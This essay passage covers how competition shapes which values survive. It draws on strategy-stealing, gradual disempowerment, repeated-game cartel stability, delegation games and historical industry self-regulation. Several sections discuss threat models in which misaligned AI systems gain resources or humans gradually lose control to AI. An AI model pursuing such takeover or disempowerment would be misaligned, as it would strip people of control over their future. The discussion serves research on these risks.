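Where leaders misjudge, block or mishandle a change, the winning strategy can still spread because those who already use it grow faster. Even a minority with foresight can speed this up. In the earlier 92-year example, the winning strategy took about 46 years to grow from 1 percent of all resources to half. If owners who hold another 19 percent switch immediately and the rest never do, it takes about 14 years to reach half and 60 to reach 99 percent. The owners who fail to switch therefore have much less time than if nobody had seen the change coming.

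Even when some strategies grow faster than others, the overall mix can change slowly. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* points out that founding new organizations and closing old ones takes time, so the strategies in use at any moment may be far from those that a theory of competition predicts for the long run. An old strategy may therefore already be losing to newer ones even if it remains common for decades.

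Growth does not always favor the best strategy either. In Levinthal's simulations with interdependent choices, organizations that improved by small steps settled on different combinations of choices, and selection reduced this variety without ending it. An organization grows as a whole, so a poor practice can spread along with the good ones it is tied to. Dosi and colleagues therefore doubt that market selection can substitute for good decisions by firms.

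## Copying the winning conduct while keeping one's own aims

A person, firm or state can adopt growth-maximizing conduct without wanting growth for its own sake. Japan's reformers copied Western armies and taxes to keep their country independent, though they gave up much of the old order in the process. An owner can save relentlessly while the competition lasts and pursue their own aims afterwards, which is the idea behind the strategy-stealing assumption.

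In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between labor, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the labor, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value. Carlsmith expects AI to outcompete people at almost every kind of labor. Human values could still compete, because AI systems could earn money and fight wars on people's behalf and hand over what they gain.

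### Fifty years without parks

Suppose two owners start with equal capital, which returns 10 percent a year, compounding continuously. One reinvests everything. The other spends 2 percent of their wealth each year on public parks. After t years, they hold these multiples of what they started with:

Reinvests everything: e^(0.1t)

Builds parks: e^(0.08t)

After 50 years, the first owner has 148 times the starting sum and the park builder has 55 times, so the first is about 2.7 times as rich. The ratio of their wealth is e^(0.02t), which depends only on the rate of spending and the time. A higher return would make both owners richer but leave the ratio unchanged.

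If the park builder waits, both owners have 148 times the starting sum after 50 years. The park builder could then spend 94 times the starting sum on parks at once and still have as much left as if they had been building all along. Building all along would have put only about 13 times the starting sum into parks. While the park builder waits, the two owners grow at the same rate, so the covariance term in the Price equation is zero and selection does not favor either owner's aims.

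### Christiano's case for patience

Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, disputed the common fear that competition will eventually eliminate empathy. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people and someone who wants to fill it with copies of themselves both need resources first. The altruist would be foolish to start by making people happy while the rival expanded unchecked. Animals cannot plan this way, so they evolved direct drives to eat and multiply. A system that can work backward from a distant goal doesn't need such drives, and Christiano argued that natural selection should then stop favoring some goals over others.

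Christiano made an exception for patience. Patient investors end up richer, as *Capital in the 22nd Century* also predicts, and people who care what government looks like in a century will use their political influence to shape that instead of trying to win today. He also expected the patient to be unusually altruistic, since most selfish wishes concern one's own near future. He acknowledged that his impression of people's long-term wishes came mostly from academics and intellectuals.

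*Should we expect the future to be good* argues that too many unknown factors will shape the future for anyone to say precisely how likely it is to be good. The inference from patience to altruism does look weak, because people who want to found a dynasty, or to see their religion triumph over all others, can also wait a long time.

Christiano returned to the subject in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Suppose AI systems that do not share human goals control 1 percent of the world's resources and people control the rest. If people divide into 99 groups with 1 percent each, and every group competes exactly as the AI does, each should end up with as much as the AI, and people should keep 99 percent. This requires that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group with similar resources has a strategy that captures as much flexible influence, meaning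 influence the group can decide how to use later.

The name comes from mathematics. In games where an extra move can never hurt, the second player can't have a guaranteed win, because the first player could make any move and then use the second player's winning strategy.

Copying works best for strategies that gather resources, since a rival can make the same investments and use the returns for its own aims. Other strategies are harder to copy. Someone might gain influence by working with people who share their values. A rival can match this only if its own values are at least as common. Christiano concluded that a majority can copy a minority's strategies, but not the reverse. He also imagined a parliament whose obscure rules allow maneuvers that help only one set of values.

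He treated the assumption as a plausible default, without offering proof, and listed eleven ways it could fail. He worried most that AI might be hard to align. If every powerful AI ended up wanting paperclips, building one would be a good strategy only for people who wanted paperclips. He also warned that people's values change over generations, that people are easy to kill or persuade, and that they care about much besides their influence over the distant future.

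### When the waiting can end

If the park builder starts spending 2 percent a year in year 50 while the other owner continues to reinvest everything, the other owner will be 2.7 times as rich as the park builder by year 100. The gap would have reached that size in year 50 if the park builder had started spending immediately, so waiting only delayed it by 50 years.

The gap would not open if the other owner began spending at the same rate. If the other owner never intends to spend, the park builder has to decide whether falling behind matters. The builder's fortune still grows by 8 percent a year, so they can build more parks every year even as their share of all capital shrinks toward zero. This is fine if laws protect their property, but dangerous if a much richer rival can buy the lawmakers or raise an army.

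A commenter on Carlsmith's talk discussed the same problem in space colonization and put the chance that defense is easier than attack there at about 80 percent. If so, whoever reached a resource first could hold it with little effort, and waiting could end once everything had an owner. But the commenter conceded that the most efficient structures in space might be easy targets. Another comment pointed out that a race to claim resources would disadvantage people who wanted time to think about how to use them.

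### Aims that cannot wait

Money left to grow for 50 years buys 148 times as much if prices stay the same, but its owner may care less about what it buys by then. If their concern for the future falls by 8 percent for each year of delay, waiting 50 years is worth 2.7 times as much to them as spending now. If it falls by 12 percent a year, waiting is worth only 37 percent as much. Some aims also have deadlines, such as feeding people who would otherwise starve this year or recording a language before its last speaker dies.

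Postponement therefore protects only the aims that can wait. Suppose a third owner spends 2 percent of their wealth each year on feeding hungry people, while the park builder puts off spending. After a century, the park builder and the owner who only wants to grow each hold 47 percent of the three owners' capital, and the third owner holds 6 percent.

Christiano thought caring about the present would reduce people's influence only once. He suggested counting only their long-term preferences, so that people who care less about the long term start with a smaller stake but can then compete as well as anyone. That is true only if they keep the two parts of their preferences separate. Suppose the third owner puts a fifth of their capital into a fund at the start, reinvests everything else, and spends only the fund's income on food. The fund pays out 2 percent of the owner's starting capital every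 year forever, and the owner never has less than 80 percent as much as the owner who only wants to grow. Someone who spends 2 percent of their current wealth each year falls below that level after about 11 years.

An owner can therefore meet a fixed need by giving up a fixed amount of influence. The loss keeps growing if spending has to grow with wealth, as it would for someone who thinks the hungry deserve a constant share of what the economy produces.

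### Strategies that suit only some aims

Copying a strategy can also destroy what the copier wanted. If clearing an ancient forest raises an owner's return from 10 to 11 percent, a rival who wants only to grow will clear any such forest it owns. An owner who wants their forest to survive can keep up by clearing it too, but no later spending will bring the forest back.

Carlsmith's extreme case is what he calls locusts, value systems whose only aim is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent sooner. That strategy would be almost worthless to anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something. Two competitors who both wanted to use it could agree to go slower, but a locust would gain nothing it wants from such an agreement.

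More ordinary differences can matter too, such as refusing to lie or steal, or having vulnerable dependents to protect. The most competitive political system might also depend on tyranny or suffering, and Carlsmith considers a century or so of success by liberal societies weak evidence against this. He admits that his argument is "a little cheat-sy," because he can choose the competitor from all possible value systems. Real competition may never produce a locust, or its rivals may notice it while it is still small.

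Willingness to risk disaster is another advantage that some people cannot copy without hurting their own aims, and Christiano included recklessness in his list. Suppose two owners compete for control of an industry, with an even chance each if both are careful. Either could instead take a gamble that wins control with a probability of 55 percent and otherwise ruins them both. An owner who cares only about winning will take it. The other owner values winning at 100, a victory by the rival at 60 and shared ruin at 0. Careful competition would be worth 80 to this owner, but the rival won't be careful. Waiting for the rival to gamble is worth 33, gambling first is worth 55 and conceding immediately is worth 60. The second owner therefore does best to concede, even though they could copy the reckless strategy exactly.

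### How competing changes what people want

The park builder's plan also fails if whoever controls the fortune no longer wants parks by year 50. Suppose they abandon the aim for good at a rate of 2 percent a year. The aim then has a 37 percent chance of lasting 50 years, and the capital still available for parks is, on average, 55 times the starting sum. An owner who had spent 2 percent a year on parks all along would have the same amount left, plus the parks already built. At a rate of 0.2 percent a year, the aim would have a 90 percent chance of lasting.

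Christiano observed in 2013 that organizations that value expansion for its own sake expand aggressively, while those that expand as a means to something else struggle to do so without compromising their values. A charitable foundation that grows has to hire, and its new staff slowly pull its aims back toward those of the population they come from. Parents cannot pass their values on exactly to their children either. He thought that machine intelligence might remove this obstacle, because its makers could choose its values directly. An owner could then give a machine fixed instructions to build parks in 50 years. If the machine instead follows the owner's current wishes, those wishes can still drift.

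*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes how competing could change people's wishes. In its scenario, people gain on their rivals by using AI systems that divert more and more of the economy to ends nobody values. Those who see the danger tend to hold back, so they start fewer companies and lose ground. Those who join in want to feel that they are acting sensibly, so they come to believe that AI deserves to inherit the world, or that nothing 20 years away matters much. They then prefer AI systems that don't contradict them, and companies supply those systems. Selection and self-justification both move the population away from its original aims, though nobody decides to give them up.

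The post then discusses whether the few people who still see clearly could rescue the situation by strategy-stealing. They could give an AI their values, let it compete, and keep their fraction of the world's wealth. But that fraction might be below 1 percent, which would achieve little if the good they could do were proportional to their resources, or if everyone voted on how to use the stars and they lost. It would also be a poor substitute for humanity working out its future together, if that was what they had wanted.

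The post presents this scenario as the best case for a view it mostly rejects, and reports that the case turned out more convincing than expected. It still describes such a large cultural change as unlikely, partly because radical shifts have often happened as an older generation died, and it predicts that people will stop dying of old age.

A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that economists usually take people's preferences as given, whereas culture largely creates them, citing anonymous social media accounts, run by people with almost no money, that influence what Elon Musk thinks. The co-author also argued that the person nominally in charge of a state or large company often serves the organization more than it serves them. Britain's tax authority, for example, still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how to spend it. The writer of *Thoughts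 on Gradual Disempowerment* answered that people will own the AI systems that produce culture. That would protect people's aims only if the owners' views stayed the same, since an owner whose views had changed would use those systems to spread the new ones.

Drift also creates differences between owners that selection can act on. Carlsmith suggests that coming to value power or growth for its own sake may be a competitive advantage. Suppose 100 equally rich owners want wealth for other purposes, and all postpone their spending for 50 years. By then, ten of them have come to love accumulation itself and keep saving, while the other 90 start spending 2 percent of their capital a year as planned. The ten start with a tenth of all capital and hold half of it about 110 years later.

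### Values that competition might produce by itself

A different reply to the fear of competition is that good values don't need protection from it, because competition created them. In a December 2025 talk, *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge points out that plankton have competed fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean without one kind replacing all the others. When a species becomes very common, others gain by specializing against it. Human kindness and loyalty also evolved under competition, because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't, and anger at cheats helps sustain that cooperation. Rival AI systems might develop something similar for the same reasons.

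Millidge says this holds only if no competitor is stronger than all the others combined, and if competitors can gain from trade, meet repeatedly and remember who cheated. AI could break several of these conditions, for example if systems merged instead of trading. Even if the conditions hold, competitors gain mainly from cooperating with those who can offer something in return. Carlsmith therefore doubts that these gains would lead them to be kind to the weak, who could include people whose labor has lost its value.

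Millidge also thinks that moral rules such as "do not steal" exist because people can't calculate exactly when stealing would pay. Competitors with enough computing power could work it out case by case and might have no such values. So his argument is strongest when competitors have limited foresight and must care about cooperation to be good at it, while Christiano's is strongest when they have enough foresight to do whatever wins without caring about it. A competitor with middling foresight might get neither benefit, if it can see when cheating pays but can't hold on to a long-term aim while it cheats.

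## When rivals can keep a joint restraint

Rivals can also protect their aims by agreeing that none of them will use a strategy that would benefit any one of them individually. This joint restraint fails if members defect, meaning they break it for private gain. In a Prisoner's Dilemma that people play only once, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If the players expect to meet again, a defector may lose more later than it gains now.

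### Patience and the time it takes to notice

Suppose two companies each earn R per period if both hold back and P if both compete. A company that competes while the other holds back earns T, the highest of the three. A payoff in the next period is worth δ times as much as the same payoff now. Each company holds back until it notices that the other has defected, which takes k periods, and then competes forever. The two choices are worth:

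Keep the restraint: R / (1 − δ)

Defect: (T(1 − δᵏ) + Pδᵏ) / (1 − δ)

Keeping the restraint is at least as good if:

δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. δ must then be at least 0.5 if each company notices cheating after one period, and at least 0.84 if noticing takes four periods.

The left-hand side, δᵏ, is the weight a company gives to the day the others discover its cheating. In this example, that day must matter at least half as much as today. For a company that discounts the future by 5 percent a year, this holds if the others notice within about 13 years, so ordinary impatience rarely destroys a restraint. But δ also reflects the chance that the companies will still be dealing with each other. If there is a 30 percent chance each year that they will stop, the limit falls to about 20 months. If both know when their last period will be, restraint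 fails from the start, because neither has anything to lose by cheating in the last period, and therefore nothing to lose in the one before it, and so on back to the first.

Even when the condition holds, restraint is only one possible outcome. If each company expects the other to compete forever, competing is its best choice, however patient it is. Farrell observes in *The Oligopoly Problem, Trigger Strategies, and “Coordinated Effects”* that deliberate threats of this kind require careful coordination. The companies have to share an understanding of what counts as cheating and what will follow it.

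### Leads that outlast the cheating

The condition assumes that a defector loses its advantage once the others respond. If it instead keeps a lead worth L per period, L replaces P in the condition. When L is at least as large as R, the company will defect however patient it is.

The table compares a lead that disappears once the cheating is discovered with one that lasts. In the lasting case, L starts at 1 and rises by 0.5 for every period the cheating goes unnoticed.

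| Periods before the other notices | Smallest δ if the lead disappears | Smallest δ if the lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.84 | None is enough |

The ten owners who each want the largest share of all capital have this problem. If one of them reinvests nine-tenths of its return for a year while the others keep to half, its share rises from 10 percent to about 10.3 percent. If the others then reinvest nine-tenths too, all ten grow equally fast, so the defector keeps its larger share forever. To deter defection, the others would have to take back more than the defector gained, perhaps from a deposit that every owner paid in advance.

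### Punishment when nobody has cheated

Firms often can't see directly what their rivals do. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, model firms that sell identical goods and see only the market price. The price may be low because a rival has secretly produced too much or because customers have bought less. The firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then limit production again.

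In equilibrium, no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows this. Price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. The firms take part even though they know that weak demand caused the low prices, because each would start to overproduce if low prices didn't trigger a price war.

The payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 show how much these false alarms cost. Let q be the chance of an alarm in a period when everyone holds back, and s the chance when one company cheats. Each alarm starts m periods of competition. Restraint holds if:

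(s − 2q)(δ − δᵐ⁺¹) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 0.9, q = 0.1 and s = 0.6, punishment must last at least four periods. The companies then spend two-sevenths of their time competing, although neither ever cheats. If better monitoring lowers q to 0.02 and raises s to 0.9, two periods of punishment are enough, and they compete only about 4 percent of the time. If cheating no more than doubles the chance of an alarm, no punishment is long enough to deter it, because cheating doubles what a company earns above the competitive payoff.

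Green and Porter show that a working cartel can produce repeated price collapses, which economists had often taken as a sign that firms were trying and failing to form one. An occasional breakdown is therefore weak evidence that a restraint has failed for good.

### Many rivals, and rivals who never agreed

Restraint can be harder to keep in larger groups because each member has more to gain by defecting. Suppose n firms share a monopoly's profit equally, a firm that undercuts the rest takes all of it, and open competition leaves no profit. The condition then becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n, so δᵏ must be at least 0.5 for two firms, 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred.

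Larger groups also have more false alarms. If each member has a 1 percent chance per period of wrongly appearing to cheat, a group of ten has a false alarm in about 10 percent of periods and a group of a hundred in about 63 percent. In Green and Porter's model, the firms cannot identify a suspect, so they all suffer the punishment after every alarm.

Outsiders can end a restraint that every member wants to keep, as Commodore Perry's American warships did when they reached Japan. Even the possibility that an outsider will arrive weakens the restraint. If δ is 0.9 and the companies take four periods to notice cheating, δᵏ is 0.66 and restraint holds in the two-company example. A 10 percent chance each period that an outsider will arrive and force everyone to compete lowers the figure to 0.43, so the companies defect before any outsider has appeared.

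### Shared pastures without a ruler

Some communities have kept restraints for centuries. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied such cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990), including the Swiss village of Törbel. A rule from 1517 forbade its citizens to send more cows to the shared mountain pasture than they could feed over the winter. The official who fined offenders could keep half of each fine, so he had a reason to look for them.

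Ostrom compared communities that had managed a shared resource for a long time with others that had failed. The lasting arrangements generally met these conditions:

- The resource has clear boundaries, and everyone knows who may use it.
- The rules suit local conditions, and what members may take is in proportion to what they contribute.
- Most of the people who live under the rules can help change them.
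- Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness of the offense.
- Members have a cheap, quick way to settle disputes.
- Outside governments let the users make their own rules.
- Large systems consist of smaller groups that govern themselves within larger ones.

Several of these address weaknesses in the repeated game. Monitors catch cheating sooner, and clear boundaries keep outsiders from taking what members have saved. When first penalties are small, a false alarm leads to a minor fine instead of setting off retaliation.

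Herders differ from companies or states in a technology race, however, because a villager who sneaks an extra cow onto the pasture gains some milk but not the power to take over the village. No ruler managed the resource for these communities, but the condition about outside governments implies that many of them lived under a state that could protect their arrangement. Rival states have no government above them to do this.

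### Bostrom's single decision-maker

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worried that competition might favor beings that do nothing but work and multiply, with no place for humor, love, play or perhaps even consciousness. He argued that only a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, could reliably steer evolution. A singleton could tax or limit the fastest growers and support beings whose lives had the qualities it wanted to preserve.

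In Bostrom's usage, a singleton might be a democratic world government or a dictatorship, and it could leave most decisions to others. It would need to prevent serious internal challenges and have no external rivals. In the repeated game, it would detect defection early, take back any lead a defector gained, and leave no one outside the joint restraint.

His argument is strongest over very long periods. A restraint with a 1 percent chance of failing each year has a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting five centuries. If a single failure can let fast growers take over permanently, almost any voluntary agreement will eventually be too weak. But a singleton can fail too, and if it adopts bad aims, nobody is left to compete with it. A treaty that lasts 50 years may also be worth having if people use the time to build something stronger.

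### The few-leaders objection

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that leaders could coordinate quite easily on advanced AI, because only dozens of people control the leading AI companies and states, and they deal with one another repeatedly. If AI developers have solved alignment, truthful AI systems could warn these leaders that they are about to lose their power through competition, and help them reach a deal. By the post's guess, a loss of power by all humans would then be about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

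A joint restraint is easier to keep when there are few rivals. In the shared-market example, three companies need δᵏ to be at least 0.67, while 20 need 0.95. But the figure of 20 comes from the post's own attempt to make the opposing case. That scenario has about 20 leading AI companies, several competing blocs of countries and hundreds of firms adapting AI products, with hundreds of senior employees, officials and owners having a say. An agreement among the people at the top also works only if their organizations keep it, and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* denies that a few dozen people control states and large companies.

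Repeated dealings help only if a company that loses one round can still compete in the next. Suppose a company that cheats has some chance of gaining a decisive, permanent lead, worth 5 per period, before anyone notices. With the usual payoffs, if that chance is at least one half, the company will cheat no matter how patient it is. According to the post, any loss of human influence is likely to be gradual, which would give leaders time to see it and respond. That is a good reply if leads also build slowly, but AI that speeds up AI research could make a short period of undetected cheating decisive.

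Truthful warnings could make restraint much easier to keep. If leaders learn that mutual competition will bring them a payoff of −5 instead of 1, the weight they must give to what happens after cheating is discovered falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The chance of a decisive lead needed to justify cheating rises from 50 percent to 80 percent. But a truthful adviser might also tell a leader that a secret project has a 90 percent chance of success, which would justify cheating even at the higher threshold.

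Leaders may also care too little about the outcome for a warning to change their plans. In the post's opposing case, leaders survive and stay comfortable while AI wastes the distant future, so they lose little by their own standards. Someone who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that a leader might knowingly accept an eventual AI takeover in exchange for a century of wealth and power first. Each leader who accepts this bargain puts pressure on the others, who need power now to have any later. Another reply raised the question of why political leaders so often choose bad advisers today when better ones are available.

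### Agreeing on the terms

Leaders who all want a deal still have to agree on how to divide the gains, and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* pointed out that there may be no clearly correct way to do so. Suppose two leaders can share 6 per period by holding back. A leader who cheats earns 5 per period until the other detects it, and then each earns 1 under open competition. If δ is the discount factor and detection takes k periods, a leader keeps the agreement if their share is at least 5 − 4δᵏ. Only an equal split works when δᵏ is 0.5, but any division that gives each leader at least 1.8 works when it is 0.8. Patience and quick detection therefore make an agreement more stable, but they also widen the range of divisions the leaders can disagree over.

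Better AI might not settle such arguments. Duvenaud is not certain whether these problems become easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. He imagines local governments in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The diplomats might find a settlement, or they might rush to make binding threats before the others can. A government with a weaker diplomat might refuse a complicated power-sharing deal for fear that the terms would eventually leave it powerless.

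The leaders would also have to check that everyone was complying. The post describes a vicious circle in which one country's AI would have to inspect the training data and code of another country's AI before trusting its promises. The other country would refuse because it feared the inspecting AI would pass on its secrets, and it couldn't trust that AI without inspecting it first. Outside evaluators who work inside the companies might solve this problem.

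The post still predicts that power will be concentrated enough to make coordination manageable. That is plausible if the race is slow and the leaders can see what the others are doing, but much less plausible if it is fast and companies can run it in secret. A successful agreement would also mainly protect those who made it.

### Obedient agents, uncooperative results

Duvenaud's claim that loyal AI representatives may still fail to solve a shared problem has a formal counterpart. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024), study games in which each principal hands all decisions to one agent. The agents choose the actions, and the principals receive payoffs that depend on what all the agents do. Four measures, each running from 0 to 1, describe the agents:

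- Individual alignment is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's.
- Individual capability is how well an agent pursues its own preferences, given what the others do.
- Collective alignment is how similar the agents' preferences are to one another.
- Collective capability is how far the agents can overcome conflicts between their preferences, whether through promises, communication, norms or institutions.

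Sourbut and colleagues prove that the four can occur in any combination, so we can't tell from an agent's obedience how well it can cooperate with other agents.

The proof that obedience is not enough uses a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each principal gets 0.99 if both agents cooperate and 0.01 if both defect. If only one agent defects, its principal gets 1 and the other gets 0. Each agent shares its principal's goals exactly and makes no mistakes. Each principal gets more if its agent defects, whatever the other agent does, so both agents defect and each principal gets 0.98 less than under mutual cooperation. With other payoffs, this loss can be arbitrarily close to 1, the full range of possible payoffs.

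These agents meet only once. If they met repeatedly and noticed cheating after one period, the condition for restraint would require a δ of only about 0.01. The result therefore shows that obedience does not create cooperation, but cooperation may not be hard to achieve by other means.

Sourbut and colleagues also derive a limit on how much the principals can lose. If the agents are fully aligned and individually competent, and their payoffs are on the same scale as their principals', the limit on the average loss per principal is:

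(1 − CC)(w* − w₀)

Here CC is collective capability, w* is the highest average payoff the agents could achieve, and w₀ is the average payoff in the worst Nash equilibrium. In the earlier example, the payoffs were 3 for mutual restraint, 1 for mutual competition, and 0 for a company that holds back alone. Each principal could then lose 2 if the agents had no collective capability, but at most 0.5 if CC were 0.75.

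Giving the agents similar preferences doesn't guarantee a good result either. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* proves this with the Traveler's Dilemma. In a common version, two travelers each claim between $2 and $100 for identical lost luggage. The airline pays both of them the lower claim, but adds $2 for the traveler who made it and subtracts $2 from the other's payment. The travelers have similar preferences because their payments never differ by more than $4. But each gains by claiming slightly less than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim $2.

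In simulations of randomly generated games with about ten outcomes, the principals did better as each of the four measures rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, which Sourbut and colleagues attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games. But random games are weak evidence of how often real principals face something like a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Agents with perfect scores for obedience, competence and collective capability will reach an outcome in which no principal can gain without another losing. But several such outcomes may exist, and the agents may give some principals' interests more weight than others, so they may not produce the largest total benefit. The principals, or whoever designs their agents, still have to decide how to share the gains.

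## What happened to past agreements to hold back

Arguments over how to divide the gains have ended many real agreements too. The best evidence comes from cartels, in which firms agree to charge more or produce less than they would in competition. In 1964 the economist George Stigler argued that cartels are unstable because each member can gain by secretly cutting its price. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, checked this claim against studies of cartels from the nineteenth century to the 1990s.

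### How long cartels last

Cartels lasted about five years on average, though many collapsed within a year and others survived for decades. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a century before it first broke down. American salt producers formed one cartel after another in the nineteenth century, and each fell apart within a year or two because newcomers could easily start making salt.

Levenstein and Suslow also looked at detailed histories of nineteen industries, with about fifty cartels in total. New producers, attracted by the high prices, broke up just over a third of these cartels. Bargaining problems ended about a quarter, war 15 percent and legal action a little over 10 percent. Cheating ended only three cartels. In other studies, cheating and disagreement together account for between 24 and 59 percent of breakdowns, so those figures don't show how much damage secret cheating does.

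Successful cartels worked hard to make cheating easy to detect. In the citric acid cartel of 1991–95, senior executives set the terms and managers exchanged sales figures every month. A company that sold more than its quota had to buy citric acid the next year from a member that had sold less, so it gave back some of its gain. American sugar refiners accused of cheating could defend themselves before their trade association, and other refiners usually ignored or matched a violation without starting a price war. Levenstein and Suslow conclude that an actual price war is rarely a sign of a healthy cartel, though they accept that the threat of one may help. In Green and Porter's model, by contrast, price wars keep a cartel together.

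Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had caught since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average. A third of those that survived five years also survived ten, which implies that about 20 percent of the remaining cartels ended each year during that period. Cartels that compensated members whose sales fell short were less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against cheats were more likely to, though retaliation may be a symptom of a weak cartel as well as a cause of its breakup. Cartels were also less stable when a member was close to bankruptcy. The condition for restraint in a repeated game would predict this, because such a firm cares little about later profits.

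Antitrust authorities ended almost 80 percent of these cartels, partly because the sample contains only cartels that they caught. But some members also reported a cartel once it was no longer profitable. The chemical company Rhône-Poulenc told the European Commission about a cartel in methionine, a feed additive, after a large rival refused to join and prices stopped responding to the cartel's efforts. It did not mention its cartel in methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the whole world market. Outsiders could also quickly make a cartel worthless. The vitamin B6 cartel gave up in 1994, after Chinese producers raised their share of the world market from 3 percent to 48 percent in two years.

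### The distillers' broadcast ban

American distillers kept liquor advertisements off the radio from 1936 and off television from 1948, although no federal law required them to. Anyone with a radio or television could check whether they were keeping to the ban.

Beer and wine makers had never joined the agreement. The Cato Institute's *Harmonizing Alcohol Ads* notes that distillers had resented their rivals' greater freedom to advertise for years. By 1996, liquor sales had been falling for about 15 years, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads*.

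In March 1996, the distiller Seagram showed a whiskey commercial on cable television during an equestrian event, and in June it ran the commercial on an NBC station in Corpus Christi, Texas. Seagram said the industry's voluntary ban on broadcast advertising penalized distillers because beer and wine faced no restrictions (Los Angeles Times, *Other News*, 1996). President Clinton asked the industry to uphold the ban, but Seagram planned commercials for a second brand and on more stations (Los Angeles Times, *Seagram Plans More TV Ads for Whiskey*). On November 7, the distillers' trade association dropped the ban for all its members. Within two years, Seagram's advertisements had appeared in 51 television markets and 119 radio markets (Los Angeles Times, 1998).

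The other distillers knew immediately that Seagram had broken the voluntary ban on advertising, but they could punish it only by advertising too. That was a weak threat to a company losing customers to beer and wine. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press says a Supreme Court decision also partly prompted the distillers' association to change its policy. If distillers thought the decision made a legal ban less likely, they had less reason to keep a voluntary one.

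The major television networks continued to refuse liquor commercials. NBC became the first to accept them in December 2001 and showed one for Smirnoff vodka, but it abandoned the plan the following March under pressure from Congress, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported. Networks own stations that need federal licenses, so they had more to fear from annoying Congress than distillers did, which may be why their part of the ban lasted longer than the distillers' part.

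### Chemical makers and nuclear operators

Two other American industries promised to behave better after disasters turned the public against them. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. In 1989 the industry's main trade association started a program called Responsible Care and required all of its roughly 180 members to adopt it.

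King and Lenox (2000) describe the program's terms in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Members accepted ten principles and more than 100 management practices on matters such as waste, worker safety and emergency planning. They had to keep reducing pollution, but the program set no amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist," and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

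King and Lenox used government records on about 3,600 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They totaled each plant's emissions, weighted by toxicity, and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of that size in that line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the program. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for lasting differences between companies, but they never found that members improved faster.

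The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at about their earlier pace. Membership may have protected poor performers by making them look like other members. But members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The program later became stricter. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative replied that the association had replaced its old codes and introduced a security program that outsiders verify.

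After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), as a presidential panel had recommended. Its members include every American company that operates a nuclear plant, 26 in all according to James Ellis, a former head of the institute. INPO sends teams to inspect their plants. In E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, a consultant says that its oversight goes "well beyond" that of the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

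INPO normally keeps its findings confidential, but it can pass them to the regulator. It had done so twice by the time King and Lenox wrote, and in one case the regulator shut down the plant. The political scientist Joseph Rees called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet." He titled his book *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all the operators. Rees considered INPO a striking success.

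It is hard to tell how much of that success was due to INPO, because the regulator also became stricter after Three Mile Island. Restraint was easier for these companies than for most. Regulation limited economic competition between them, and a plant that avoids breakdowns sells more electricity, so each operator profited individually from much of what INPO asked for. INPO was still active in 2025, when it and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission completed the manuscript of the commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

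In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission considered proposing a similar body for the oil industry. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any such body would have to supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

### The broadcasters' code

From 1952 the National Association of Broadcasters, whose members included the three major networks, had a code that limited television advertising. *United States v. National Ass'n of Broadcasters*, an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, describes the rules. The code limited the minutes of commercials a station could carry each hour. Network affiliates could interrupt a prime-time program at most four times an hour, with no more than five announcements in a row. The code also barred advertisers from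 promoting two products in one short commercial.

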